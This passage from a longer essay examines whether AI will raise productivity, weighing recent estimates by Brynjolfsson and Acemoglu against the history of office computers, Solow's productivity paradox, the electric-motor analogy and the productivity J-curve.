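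The 95% figure comes from findings on AI tools for particular business tasks. About 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had tried one and 5% had put one into use with a measurable benefit. The 95% therefore includes organisations that had never tried one. About a quarter of those that tried one succeeded. The researchers looked for a measurable benefit within about six months, which would miss gains that depend on a longer reorganisation, and they did not count time that employees saved with ordinary chatbots. The sample was also too small and informal to represent business as a whole.

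### Why national figures cannot settle it

Brynjolfsson announced that the AI take-off was visible, estimating that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. If AI caused the whole difference, it added 1.3 percentage points to growth that year.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives a far smaller estimate. The economist works upwards from individual tasks using a simple formula:

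gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that firms could profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% gain over the decade in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and equipment. The estimate therefore leaves out any growth from buying more computers.

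The cost-saving estimate came from two early experiments, including the customer-support study, so the same objection applies to it as to other results from old tools. If AI could handle three times as many tasks and save twice as much on each, the gain would be about 4% over ten years, or 0.4 percentage points a year. That would be important, but less than a third of the increase Brynjolfsson pointed to. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could matter more than cheaper versions of existing work.

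A contribution of 0.4 percentage points would be hard to detect. The revision that prompted Brynjolfsson's announcement cut the estimate of jobs US employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The difference is about a quarter of one per cent of all jobs, so the revision alone raised estimated output per worker by about the same percentage. Productivity also changes when firms delay hiring or low-paid workers lose their jobs, and it fell in 2022 for reasons that had little to do with AI.

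AI can also raise national output before it makes any office more productive, because building data centres counts as production even if nobody has yet used them for anything worthwhile. When output grows quickly during a construction boom, economists have to separate the value of the buildings and equipment from the value of what people do with AI.

Comparisons between industries are also hard to interpret, because the industries that use AI most are unlike the others. Software firms adopted it early, and their productivity was often already growing quickly. Comparisons of Danish workers have the same problem on a smaller scale, because chatbot users were already better paid before ChatGPT appeared. A better comparison would link company accounts to records of when each firm adopted AI and how heavily its staff use it. Chen and Stratton had such adoption records for software firms, but they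 measured output in completed tasks, not sales.

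## What did early office computers do to office work?

Counting completed tasks and measuring sales can lead to different conclusions about office computers too. From the 1950s, US firms used computers to run payrolls, send bills and keep accounts, and later to print reports for managers. In the New York firms that Attewell surveyed, the volume of work rose almost as fast as output per worker, so the firms employed about as many people as before. It is harder to establish whether customers benefited from the extra work.

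### Payroll, one step at a time

Payroll was the most common administrative use of the first office computers, according to the historian Thomas Haigh in a 2001 article for *Business History Review*. In the summer of 1957, the National Office Management Association surveyed almost 4,000 firms. Of those with at least 5,000 office workers, half already had a computer of the largest class, worth a million dollars or more, and another 14% were waiting for their first.

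These machines had only enough memory for a simple program, a few running totals and one record at a time, so programmers divided a payroll into perhaps ten or twenty "runs". In each run the computer read a tape, did one small job on every employee's record and wrote the results to another tape for the next run. One run might only deduct union dues from pay that an earlier run had worked out. Programmers fitted each program so closely to the machine that even a slight change could be a major undertaking.

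Specialists in a central department wrote the programs, not the people who needed the results. Many of these specialists had previously run the firm's punched-card machines. The department usually answered to the controller, the executive in charge of the accounts. Experienced programmers were scarce and could easily find work elsewhere. Haigh writes that they formed closer ties with one another than with the firm's other employees.

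Firms bought computers to replace clerks, but computers and programmers were expensive and clerks were cheap. A 1963 study by the consulting firm McKinsey found that two-thirds of large companies were failing to save money with computers. McKinsey blamed management more than technology, and recommended using computers for managers' problems as well as clerical ones. Haigh notes that many experts of the time identified the same failure, and that each tended to recommend whatever they were trained to provide.

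### Reports for managers

A management information system (MIS) is a computer system that gives managers regular reports on an organisation's performance. Its early promoters wanted it to do much more. In 1959 the consultant Charles Stein described one integrated system that would meet the information needs of managers at every level. Others drew it as a pyramid, with payroll and invoices at the bottom, routine reports in the middle, and at the top forecasts and models that executives could use to test decisions.

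Much of the enthusiasm for management information systems (MIS) came from "systems men", who designed their firms' forms and office procedures and wanted more influence. A 1959 survey of their association's members in 1,100 companies found that about 80% of their departments handled work such as forms and procedure manuals, while few did the broader studies of management that they regarded as their proper work. An MIS would give them a reason to reorganise other departments and report directly to top management. Computer makers also liked the idea, because an MIS required bigger machines and its benefits were nearly impossible to measure. The head of MIS at General Electric argued that if cost savings could justify a system, it was not an MIS.

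Haigh found no record of a major company completing a fully integrated system in the 1960s or 1970s. Designers planned to ask each manager what information the job required, but the managers could not say exactly, and their needs would have changed by the time the system was ready. The programs also shared files, so a small change to one could disable others.

Instead, firms tended to add long statistical reports to the programs they already had and call the result an MIS. William Zani, a Harvard business professor, complained that such systems covered managers' desks with "costly, voluminous, and probably irrelevant printouts". Managers received these reports but rarely used the computer themselves. In 1966, the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton surveyed 33 manufacturers. All said they were working towards a total system, but none planned to put a terminal in its boardroom.

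Some of the systems were useful. John Dearden, an expert on financial controls and the most outspoken critic of MIS, accepted that computers had helped firms coordinate production, distribution and ordering. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, let travel agents see which flights had seats and book them. Haigh points out that a reservation clerk needs up-to-the-minute figures more obviously than a senior manager does. A clerk working from last week's figures might sell the same seat twice.

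### Ackoff's five assumptions

Russell Ackoff, an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, found most of the management information systems he had seen in use disappointing, and some had failed outright. In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Ackoff (1967) traced the trouble to five assumptions that designers commonly made.

They assumed that managers' main problem was a shortage of relevant information. Ackoff agreed that managers lacked some facts they needed, but thought they suffered more from a surplus of irrelevant ones. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages that went from desk to desk, and estimated that he received 43 hours of unsolicited reading a week. A good system would therefore have to filter and condense information.

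Ackoff's colleagues tested how much an article could be shortened before readers learned less from it. They chose eight articles from their own field, four that experts considered above average and four below. Writers cut each to two-thirds and one-third of its length by removing words, and also wrote a short abstract. Students then read one version of an article and took a test written by its author. Those who read the one-third version did as well as those who read the full article. Those who read only the abstract scored lower than full-article readers on the above-average articles but higher on the below-average ones. Only two students read each version of each article, so Ackoff called the sample too small for general conclusions.

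Designers also assumed that managers need whatever information they ask for. Ackoff thought that people who do not understand a problem ask for everything to be safe. At a major oil company, marketing managers listed almost 70 variables that might affect sales at a new service station, and researchers added about half that number. Their statistical analysis kept about 35. Another team then predicted sales better using only one of the variables, traffic flow.

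Even the right information may not improve a decision. A manager scheduling a factory may know every order and every machine's capacity but still have too many possible schedules to compare by judgement alone. Ackoff recommended giving managers a rule for such decisions, or at least showing them how their earlier choices had turned out.

Better communication between departments can do harm when their targets conflict. Ackoff described, with admitted exaggeration, a department store that judged its sales department on total sales and its purchasing department on how quickly stock sold. The sales manager asked for generous quantities to avoid running out. The purchasing manager had the same forecasts and knew the request was optimistic, so he planned to buy less. When the sales manager learned this, he changed the price, and the purchasing manager cut the order again. If they had continued,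 the store would have ended up with nothing to sell, so it stopped the two departments from communicating.

The last assumption was that managers need to know how to use a system but not how it works. One company's division had spent some $2 million on a computerised stock-control system and, a year later, wanted to replace the equipment with something several times as expensive. The company's chairman asked Ackoff about it. Ackoff took about 30 parts that had been overstocked when the system arrived and plotted their stock levels from old daily reports. For more than half of them, the program had mixed up the maximum stock level and the reorder level.

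Suppose the firm wanted to hold at most 1,000 of a bolt and to reorder when only 200 were left. The faulty program would reorder as soon as the number fell to 1,000, so the shelves would stay almost full. Ackoff estimated that the system cost nearly $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced, mostly because of excess stock. At that rate, the extra cost would exceed the price of the equipment in 14 months. The evidence had been in the daily reports, but the managers had felt too ignorant about computers to ask simple questions.

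Ackoff chose his examples from his own experience to make a point, so they can't show how often systems failed. Companies whose systems worked also had less reason to ask for his help. His article has nevertheless become a classic. Lyytinen and Grover (2017), whose paper *Management Misinformation Systems* borrows his title, say that researchers still regard Ackoff's arguments as valid and rarely debate them. They suggest that filtering is no longer the main difficulty, because data that looks irrelevant may turn out to matter. For example, a shop might drop an expensive product that loses money, and only then find that it had been attracting customers who also bought more profitable goods.

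### A systems engineer's reply

Designers had an answer to complaints about printouts. Eldred Nelson, an engineer at the technology company TRW, gave one in *Letters to the Editor*, an exchange in the journal that had published Ackoff (Nelson, Hatheway and Hoos, 1972). He was replying to Ida Hoos, a University of California researcher who had criticised information systems in public planning, but much of his letter also applies to Ackoff's argument.

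Nelson defined information as a reduction in uncertainty. By this definition, a long printout may contain less information than a short one, and a system that overwhelms its users with paper is a bad information system. Most of the information people use at work comes from conversations, meetings and reading. Nelson thought critics should therefore ask whether a system helps the people responsible for a decision, rather than whether it solves their problem for them.

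This is a fair defence of the idea, but Nelson conceded much of the complaint about what firms had installed by acknowledging that most computer systems of the day produced bulky reports that people had to work through by hand to extract anything useful. TRW had also carried out one of the projects that Hoos criticised. Hoos replied that she had objected to experts' claims that they could solve social problems, and mocked the miles of paper consumed in "the busy work of data collection".

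### Almost twice the output from the same staff

Unlike Ackoff and Hoos, Attewell measured how much extra work computers produced, using a survey of 187 firms in the New York area. Managers gave complete figures for 489 applications, each consisting of a computerised task or group of tasks and the employees who did it. One application might handle bills, another might take orders and print shipping slips, and a third might assess the risk of loans.

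Output per worker rose 78% and the volume of work rose 76%, so the labour needed fell by only about 1% (1.76 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 0.99). A department of 100 people could have done its old amount of work with about 56, but it needed about 99 to do the new amount.

Firms cut staff on 19% of the applications in the survey, sometimes sharply, added staff on 20% and made no change on the other 61%. Across the whole sample, the losses equalled 1.7% of all jobs at the firms and the gains equalled 3%, so employment rose by 1.3%. This rise need not conflict with the 1% fall, because the fall comes from averages that give small and large applications equal weight, while the rise comes from counting jobs.

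Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin used engineers' estimates of what computers could do to predict, wrongly, that automation would leave the United States with 11 million fewer jobs by 1990. The engineers may have been roughly right about the speed of each task, but the forecast failed partly because firms did not keep the amount of work the same.

The figures have some weaknesses. They are managers' estimates, and managers who had chosen a system had reason to think well of it. They also compare each application with whatever it replaced, which in some cases may have been an older computer rather than paper. The average application was only three or four years old.

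The survey does not show whether the additional work was waste or growth. If a wholesaler's orders were going to rise by 76% anyway, a department of 100 would have needed 176 people without the new computer. With 99 people handling the work, the computer saved the work of 77. If sales stayed the same and the department produced 76% more reports that nobody needed, the computer saved only one job. Expected growth could also have led to the computer purchase, since a firm that expects more orders has good reason to buy a better system for processing them.

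Attewell gives examples of both kinds. When banks installed cash machines, customers withdrew smaller sums more often. Banks processed more transactions and employed no fewer tellers, but customers had a convenience they plainly wanted. Medical insurers, by contrast, received many more duplicate bills once hospitals and doctors had computers to print them, and clerks had to take care not to pay for the same treatment twice. This was one reason insurers bought their own computers. The extra billing and checking counted as work, but patients received no more care.

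The survey recorded neither each firm's sales nor what happened to the additional documents, so it can't separate growth from waste. Attewell notes that from 1979 US offices' use of paper grew twice as fast as the economy, which indirectly suggests that paperwork was growing faster than production.

### More changes, but no better documents

People spent some of the time computers saved on polishing their writing. *On-Line Composition of Text* (Card, Robert and Keenan, 1984) studied people writing by hand and with a word processor. Attewell reports that those using word processors made nearly five times as many changes. Some changes corrected errors or adjusted margins and fonts, but the largest increase was in refinements to the wording. Composition experts thought fewer than half of these refinements made the text easier to understand, and the finished documents were no better than the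 handwritten ones.

A word processor could still save time on a long document that needed repeated revision or on many similar letters. But according to Attewell, people work on a document until it satisfies them, and easier editing raises their standards. He saw office workers carefully formatting and illustrating the most routine messages. Programmers likewise rewrote untidy code that already worked.

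Email could slow people down by replacing speech, which is potentially five times as fast as writing. People also tend to explain more in writing, because they can rely less on what the other person already knows. In one office, staff sent messages to colleagues sitting a few yards away because it had become rude to interrupt. This let the colleagues keep working, so the slower method was not necessarily a loss. Attewell had no figures to show whether the time lost to writing outweighed the benefit of fewer interruptions.

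Employees also had to keep learning new programs. In some organisations, typists moved from dedicated word processors to one program on a personal computer and then to another within five to ten years. Each time, much of what they had learned became useless. Attewell therefore doubted that the problem would disappear once workers got used to computers. The managers who chose the software seldom used it themselves, so switching made little extra work for them.

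### Tax auditors who felt more effective

The best of these studies, *Use and Productivity in Personal Computing* (Pentland, 1989), compared what US tax auditors believed about their computers with records of their work. The US tax authority had given laptops to more than 14,000 auditors, who could largely decide when to use them. The study used a survey of 1,110 auditors from early 1988 and the files of 1,851 audits that finished that June.

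Auditors in the survey said the computer made little difference to their speed but improved the quality of their work. They also seem to have overstated how much they used it. About 81% said they used a spreadsheet, but the files showed that only 42% did. For databases, the figures were 31% and 5%. The files covered only one month's completed cases, which may explain some of the gap.

None of the laptop's features was associated with faster audits, and three, including the spreadsheet, were associated with slower ones. Auditors may have reserved the spreadsheet for large, complicated cases that would have taken longer anyway, so this does not prove that spreadsheets slowed them down. But 71% of those surveyed said they sometimes or frequently used the computer for things they could have done faster by hand.

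Pentland measured quality by the amount of tax an auditor assessed per hour, which was higher in cases with word-processed reports. But a word processor is unlikely to uncover hidden income. Pentland's interviews suggested that auditors who had already found a lot of unpaid tax took more trouble over the report, because they expected an argument and wanted to look professional. One manager said that a better-looking report was "easier to sell" to the taxpayer.

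Taxpayers seem to have been less impressed by word-processed reports. They disputed 10.5% of the audits with those reports and 4.0% of the audits with handwritten ones. Again, auditors probably chose the word processor for cases they expected to be difficult, so the typed reports may not have caused the extra disputes. Pentland concluded that the computer's value to the auditors was mainly symbolic. It gave them a sense of professionalism, but the tax authority got no measurable gain in speed and no clear gain in quality.

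The survey and the files covered different auditors from the same workforce, although Attewell describes them as covering the same people. Pentland could therefore compare the two groups but could not check any auditor's opinion against that auditor's own cases. Also, nobody assigned the laptops at random, whereas the researchers in the Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment did assign Copilot at random. Pentland said a randomized experiment would have been better.

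Auditors who thought their managers would soon require them to use the laptop used it more, but rated themselves as less efficient and less effective. Those whose managers allowed extra time for learning rated themselves higher on both. Pentland warned that encouraging use for its own sake could lower productivity, because people would use the computer for tasks it did not suit.

### Managers who wanted more figures

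Subordinates often ignored or resisted instructions, and Attewell argues that managers hoped to regain control by collecting data on performance. Business schools had also taught them that good decisions depend on numbers. In several firms he studied, anyone who wanted a new machine had to submit a spreadsheet model of its costs and benefits, often with pie charts. Managers spent many hours, some at home, on proposals that an earlier generation might have made in a simple memo.

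The longer proposal could be worthwhile if, for example, ten hours of analysis kept a firm from making a mistake on a $1 million machine. But Attewell objected that firms seldom compared the cost of this analysis with its benefits. Many managers said the figures made them feel better informed and more in control, but he found no proof that their decisions improved, and experiments with spreadsheets gave mixed results.

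The number of managers in the United States rose from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988. Attewell thinks computers caused a significant part of this growth because the systems needed managing and somebody had to study the reports they produced. One insurance company that introduced email and office automation lost many clerical jobs and gained many managerial ones. The national figures are weaker evidence, because the government changed its job classifications in 1982, so the two totals are not strictly comparable, and because firms could have hired more managers for reasons unrelated to computers.

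### More sales at the same cost

American Hospital Supply's other financial results are consistent with the company using its ordering terminals to grow without becoming more efficient. Operating expenses held at 25% of sales, and gross margin stayed at 34%. Operating earnings were 9.1% of sales in 1974 and 8.6% in 1984.

The company's shareholders did well, because a similar margin on far greater sales produced much larger profits. But a company can become more efficient without lowering its ratio of costs to sales, if it passes the savings on to customers through lower prices. If the terminals had cut the cost of handling an order and competition had forced prices down by the same proportion, expenses would still have been 25% of sales.

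### Where computers saved labour

Computers have a better record in routine processing than in management reports. *The Relationship Between Investment in Information Technology and Firm Performance* (Weill, 1992) studied 33 valve makers, using six years of data from each firm's chief executive, controller and production manager. It divided computer spending by purpose. "Transactional" systems handled routine work such as taking orders and paying bills, "strategic" ones were meant to win sales, and "informational" ones included email and accounting.

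Attewell, who describes an earlier version of the study, reports that firms with more transactional computing earned a higher return on their assets and needed less office and other non-production labour for their level of sales. Strategic systems had no general benefit and seemed to hurt some results in the short term. Informational systems had no detectable effect on any result, although they accounted for 56% of the spending, compared with 22% for transactional ones. Total computer spending also showed no relationship with performance, so a study that did not separate the three types would have missed the benefit of transactional systems.

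Attewell could not give the size of that benefit, because Weill had reported only that it was statistically significant. Well-run firms might also have been more likely to computerise their routine work. With only 33 firms, the study could easily have missed a modest gain from the other systems. Even so, the pattern fits the history. Orders and bills have to be processed, and it is obvious when a computer has processed them, whereas a report may not affect its reader's decisions.

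The economist Paul Osterman found savings on a larger scale when he compared 40 US industries between 1972 and 1978. Attewell reports his finding that each 10% increase in an industry's stock of computers went with a 1.8% fall in clerical employment and a smaller fall in the number of managers. If the same relationship held for larger increases, an industry that doubled its stock of computers would employ about 12% fewer clerks.

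These figures complement Attewell's survey because they allow for changes in wages and in the industry's output. Industries that bought more computers needed fewer clerks for the same output, which would not be expected if computers had only generated unnecessary paperwork. Some of the labour saving in the 1970s therefore seems to have been real. It may not have been profitable, since the figures leave out the cost of the computers. They also do not separate factories' offices from those of banks and insurers, and Osterman's data end in 1978, before most office workers had a computer on their desk for redrafting memos or adding pie charts.

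## Why did the gains from computers take so long to appear in the statistics?

Osterman found that industries with more computers needed fewer clerks in the 1970s, but US productivity growth slowed then and stayed slow for twenty years. Economists called this the productivity paradox. Growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and people who expect delayed gains from AI often cite that recovery. Their argument depends on why the gains from computers were hard to find before then.

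### Solow's remark and the figures behind it

Solow (1987), in *We'd Better Watch Out*, wrote that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He was reviewing a book about American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman for the New York Times Book Review. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable machines had revolutionised factories, but wrote that they did not need to show any break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that everybody felt a technological revolution had taken place, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan.

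US productivity growth slowed sharply after 1972. Output per hour in private business outside farming grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996, according to Paul David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

Productivity looked worse in offices than in factories. In 1984 Stephen Roach expected a surge in productivity among office workers in services, because firms were giving them so much new equipment. Attewell reports that Roach instead found growth of only 0.7% a year between 1982 and 1987. That left white-collar productivity no higher than in the mid-1960s, although service industries had received 84% of the country's investment in information technology.

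Roach also found that, across the economy, output per production worker rose by 16.9% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell by 6.6%. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) explains why this comparison can mislead. Suppose a delivery firm has ten drivers and five clerks. It buys a scheduling program, hires one more clerk to run it, and makes the same deliveries with eight drivers. Output per clerk has fallen by 17%, but the firm now needs 14 people instead of 15.

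Studies of individual firms avoid that problem, but their results were also discouraging. Gary Loveman examined 60 business units, mostly large manufacturing divisions in the United States and Europe, from 1978 to 1984. In most of his statistical models, extra spending on computers added nothing to output. Paul Strassmann surveyed 292 mainly manufacturing businesses and found no relationship between computer spending and productivity. The most productive firms spent less on computers than average firms did. Most of the firms spent about 18 times as much on management information systems as on computers for operations such as taking orders, but some of the best performers spent a larger share on operations.

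Neither result is conclusive. Attewell points out that a small sample can miss a real benefit, and Brynjolfsson notes that Strassmann often used the same data as Loveman, so their findings are not fully independent. Other researchers who used Loveman's data found that computers improved three of five intermediate results, which included product quality and how quickly stock sold. The improvements were mostly too small to affect a firm's profits or market share.

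### Output that the statistics missed

Computers may have raised production in ways that statisticians did not record. Brynjolfsson gives the example of a clothing manufacturer that makes shirts in more colours and sizes. Customers value the choice, but each shirt takes more work to produce, and statisticians are likely to treat the resulting rise in price as inflation. Banks' output was even harder to measure. Official figures were based partly on the number of transactions, so if cash machines led people to write fewer cheques, a bank's measured productivity could fall.

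The measurement errors could be large. When Martin Baily and Robert Gordon revised the government's methods for finance, insurance and property, they raised those industries' estimated productivity growth between 1973 and 1987 by 2.3 percentage points a year.

David objects that measurement errors can explain a slowdown only if they got worse. Total factor productivity rose by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. An official commission later estimated that US consumer price figures overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Adding all of that to the later period raises its growth to 1.14% a year, which is still below the earlier rate. This adjustment is also justified only if the errors began in 1966, and the commission found no reason to think they did.

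Industries with hard-to-measure output, such as finance and retailing, did grow from about half of private production to 60%, but David calculates that this shift explains only about 12% of the slowdown. He finds that one measurement error probably did grow, because statisticians were slow to include new products in their price figures and new products rose from roughly 9% of an average supermarket's range in the mid-1970s to 46% in 1992.

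If official statistics undercount hours worked, they overstate productivity. Roach raised this problem in *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, published in Issues in Science and Technology during the boom of the late 1990s. In a Harris poll, the median working week rose from 40.6 hours in 1973 to 50.8 in 1997, while official productivity figures were based on a week of about 35. Roach attributed much of the unrecorded work to laptops, mobile phones and pagers. If hours in services rose as the poll suggested, productivity there grew 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than the government estimated. However, people may exaggerate their hours in a poll.

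### Too few computers to notice

There may also have been too few computers to affect national figures. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists this as one of the common explanations, and Brynjolfsson gives a rough calculation. In the early 1990s, the country's stock of information technology was worth about 10% of a year's national output. If every dollar of that stock earned 20 cents a year, the whole stock added 2% to output:

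10% × 20% = 2%

The country took about 30 years to build up its stock of computers, so their average contribution to growth was less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Brynjolfsson estimates that any return from a 20% loss to a 40% gain would have changed annual growth by no more than about 0.1 percentage points, so national statistics could not show whether computers were an excellent investment or a waste of money.

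The figures look similar for one employee. An average office worker had about $10,000 of computer equipment, which at a 20% return would add $2,000 a year to output, compared with a cost of around $100,000 in salary and overheads to employ that person.

Firms bought a lot of computers, but the machines quickly became obsolete. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* reports that computers' share of US investment in equipment rose from almost zero in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996, after adjusting for prices. However, Roach estimated that about 60% of companies' technology budgets went on replacements and upgrades, so the total stock of computers grew much more slowly than the spending suggests.

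This explains why computers did not speed up national growth, but as David points out, it does not explain why growth collapsed. It also does not fit the industries with the most computers well. Information technology made up 38% of insurers' capital and 26% of banks', according to Roach's figures, yet productivity in finance and insurance had been falling since 1973. But output in these industries is especially hard to measure, so the decline is weak evidence that the computers were useless.

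### Wasted money and captured customers

Some of the spending may have been wasteful. The economists Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt estimated that an extra dollar US manufacturers spent on information technology brought in only about 80 cents of value. Brynjolfsson suggests that managers bought too much because they had trouble measuring the benefits, or because they still followed rules from a time when information was scarce, such as collecting every available fact before deciding.

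David describes how this could happen with personal computers, which could cost a business ten times their purchase price, including support, training and other expenses. In the 1980s they replaced dedicated word processors. Writing a business letter then involved company style sheets, file servers, backups and someone to fix the equipment. Letters and reports looked better, but David thinks the change did little for the productivity of the groups producing them.

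Computers could also be profitable without adding to production. A firm that uses them for market research may win customers from a rival, leaving total sales unchanged. If this were the main reason for the paradox, the firms that spent most on computers should have done better than the others. Loveman and Strassmann found that they did not, so winning customers from rivals cannot explain their results.

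American Hospital Supply's ordering system saved money as well as capturing customers. *Beyond Computation*, by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, describes its results under Baxter, which bought the company in 1985. Sales staff had been writing out hospitals' orders by hand at an estimated $25 to $35 each, and a large hospital could place 50,000 a year. The system saved $10 million to $15 million a year. It took an initial investment of $30 million and cost about $3 million a year to run. At that rate it paid for itself in two and a half to four and a half years. The saving was less than half a per cent of the company's 1984 sales, so a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed in the cost ratios Attewell examined.

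Larger studies are also evidence against the idea that most of the spending was wasted. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used data on more than 300 large firms from 1988 to 1992 and found that computers contributed substantially to output. Their data covered more firms than Loveman's and were more recent, so either the earlier studies had missed a benefit or firms had become better at using computers.

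### Electric motors and the factory floor

David argues that firms needed time to reorganise, and compares computers with electric motors. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. By the end of that decade, electric motors provided well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share rose from about 5% in 1899 to 11% in 1904, but did not pass 50% until the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged between 1919 and 1929, about four decades after the first stations.

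History News Network explains that a single large steam engine drove every machine in a factory through belts, so owners built factories several floors high around it. Many factories first used electric motors to turn groups of machines through the existing shafts and belts. This raised equipment costs without changing how people worked. The larger gains came after each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order materials passed through the factory.

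By David's measure, computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had at the start of the 20th century. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. David also shows mathematically that a cost-saving technology contributes most to productivity growth after it has spread more than halfway, which suggests that Solow's complaint in 1987 came too early.

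A medical manufacturer that Brynjolfsson and Hitt call MacroMed shows why reorganisation can be slow. The company bought computer-controlled machines that could switch quickly between products, stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines themselves. But experienced workers had learned that stopping a machine to change products wasted time, so they kept making large batches. The new machines were flexible enough to let them work almost as before, and unfinished goods piled up. Managers eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a handpicked young workforce. Productivity rose so much that the managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

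MacroMed is one success story, and the choice of workers may have helped as much as the new procedures. Roach objected to comparing computers with steam and electricity, which made it easier to produce physical goods. Office computers were supposed to improve thinking, which he expected to be much slower. David also warned against treating the history of electricity as a timetable for computers. Similar growth rates could be a coincidence, and a surge was not guaranteed to follow.

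### The J-curve in numbers

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) sets out the mathematics of the J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. For one year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign how the firm handles orders. The new process is worth the $1 million it cost, and afterwards lets the firm produce an extra $200,000 of goods a year with the same staff.

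| | Before | Redesign year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Goods, which statisticians count | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.2m |
| New process, which they do not count | none | $1.0m | none |
| Total production | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.2m |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% in the redesign year, although total production has not changed. It then rises by 13%, but most of that rise comes from ten people returning to their usual work, and the lasting gain is 2%. That gain is a 20% return on a $1 million investment, but statisticians who do not know about the investment will treat it as a free improvement in efficiency.

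For a whole economy, the error in productivity growth depends on three quantities:

understatement ≈ hidden investment per dollar of measured investment × measured investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Suppose firms spend $2 on reorganisation for every $1 of computers, and computer spending is 1% of output. If investment is growing by 30% a year and the stock by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points (2 × 1% × 20%). If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 10%, the figures overstate productivity growth by 0.1 points. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

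Nobody records the hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, part of the difference may be the value of better procedures and trained staff. They cite an earlier study in which each dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value, though the estimate was imprecise. But investors also pay more for a firm when it has little competition or when they are too optimistic, so a high share price doesn't prove that the firm has reorganised its work.

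### The boom and the slowdown that followed

Brynjolfsson and Hitt report in *Computing Productivity* (2000) that US productivity grew by 2.7% a year between 1995 and 2000, about twice the average rate of the previous 25 years. They call this multifactor productivity, also known as total factor productivity, but the figure looks more like growth in output per hour.

Economists disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from making computers and how much from using them. Robert Gordon argued that productivity had risen enormously in the industries that made computers, but that there was little evidence of improvement in those that used them. A small industry can speed up national productivity growth if it improves fast enough. In a hypothetical economy where computer makers account for 2% of output and their productivity rises by 30% a year, they add 0.6 percentage points to national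 productivity growth even if no other firm improves.

Using computers could raise output per hour in two further ways. Falling prices let firms give each worker more equipment, and firms could reorganise to get more out of it. In 2001 the economist Dale Jorgenson wrote that a consensus was forming around falling technology prices as the key to the surge (quoted in Dedrick et al., 2003). Cheaper computers could have produced much of the boom without any delayed benefit from reorganisation, so the boom alone does not prove David right.

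The best evidence for the delay comes from data on individual firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, compared growth in computers with growth in output at 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, additional computers contributed about as much to output as an ordinary investment would. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the difference came from changes firms made alongside the computers, such as new procedures and staff training.

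Other explanations are possible. A firm that is growing for other reasons can afford more computers. Errors in the records of a firm's computers would also distort a one-year comparison more than a seven-year one, making the short-term benefit look too small. But these data end before the boom, so computers seem to have been helping some large firms while the national figures still looked poor. That would happen if the benefits were real but the stock of computers was too small to affect the whole economy. Brynjolfsson had predicted in his 1993 review that productive computers would soon begin to show up in national output.

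Roach was still sceptical in the late 1990s. He thought that layoffs and plant closures explained much of the growth in profits, and that the next recession would show whether companies had become more productive or merely cut costs.

The faster growth lasted about a decade. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2% a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.2% between 2005 and 2021. The earlier gains can last even after growth slows. If reorganisation makes firms 10% more productive and takes ten years to spread, it adds about one percentage point a year to growth during those years. It adds nothing to growth afterwards, but the firms remain 10% more productive.

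Hidden investment may account for part of the slowdown. A later version of the J-curve paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusts for research, software and computer hardware, and estimates that total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This implies that official figures understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates. US growth in output per hour fell by more than a percentage point after the boom, so the adjustment leaves most of the slowdown unexplained.

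### What delay and busywork predict for AI

If the ten employees in the J-curve example had spent their year writing reports that nobody needed, measured output would still have been $9 million. We therefore cannot tell delayed gains from busywork using the first year's figures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked in 2018 whether hidden investment in AI was already lowering measured growth. US output grew 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly from 2010 to 2017 than from 2000 to 2007, a shortfall worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies' recorded investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion, so to explain the shortfall they would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this was plausible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when firms spent far less on AI. Hidden investment would also have to keep rising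 to hold growth down every year, because a constant amount would lower measured growth only in the first year.

If the gains from AI are only delayed, firms should get more from it after five years of use than in the first year, as the 527 firms did with computers. Time spent on training and redesign should fall as the new procedures become routine, and output per hour should then rise above its old level. New firms should benefit sooner than established ones because their staff have fewer old habits to give up.

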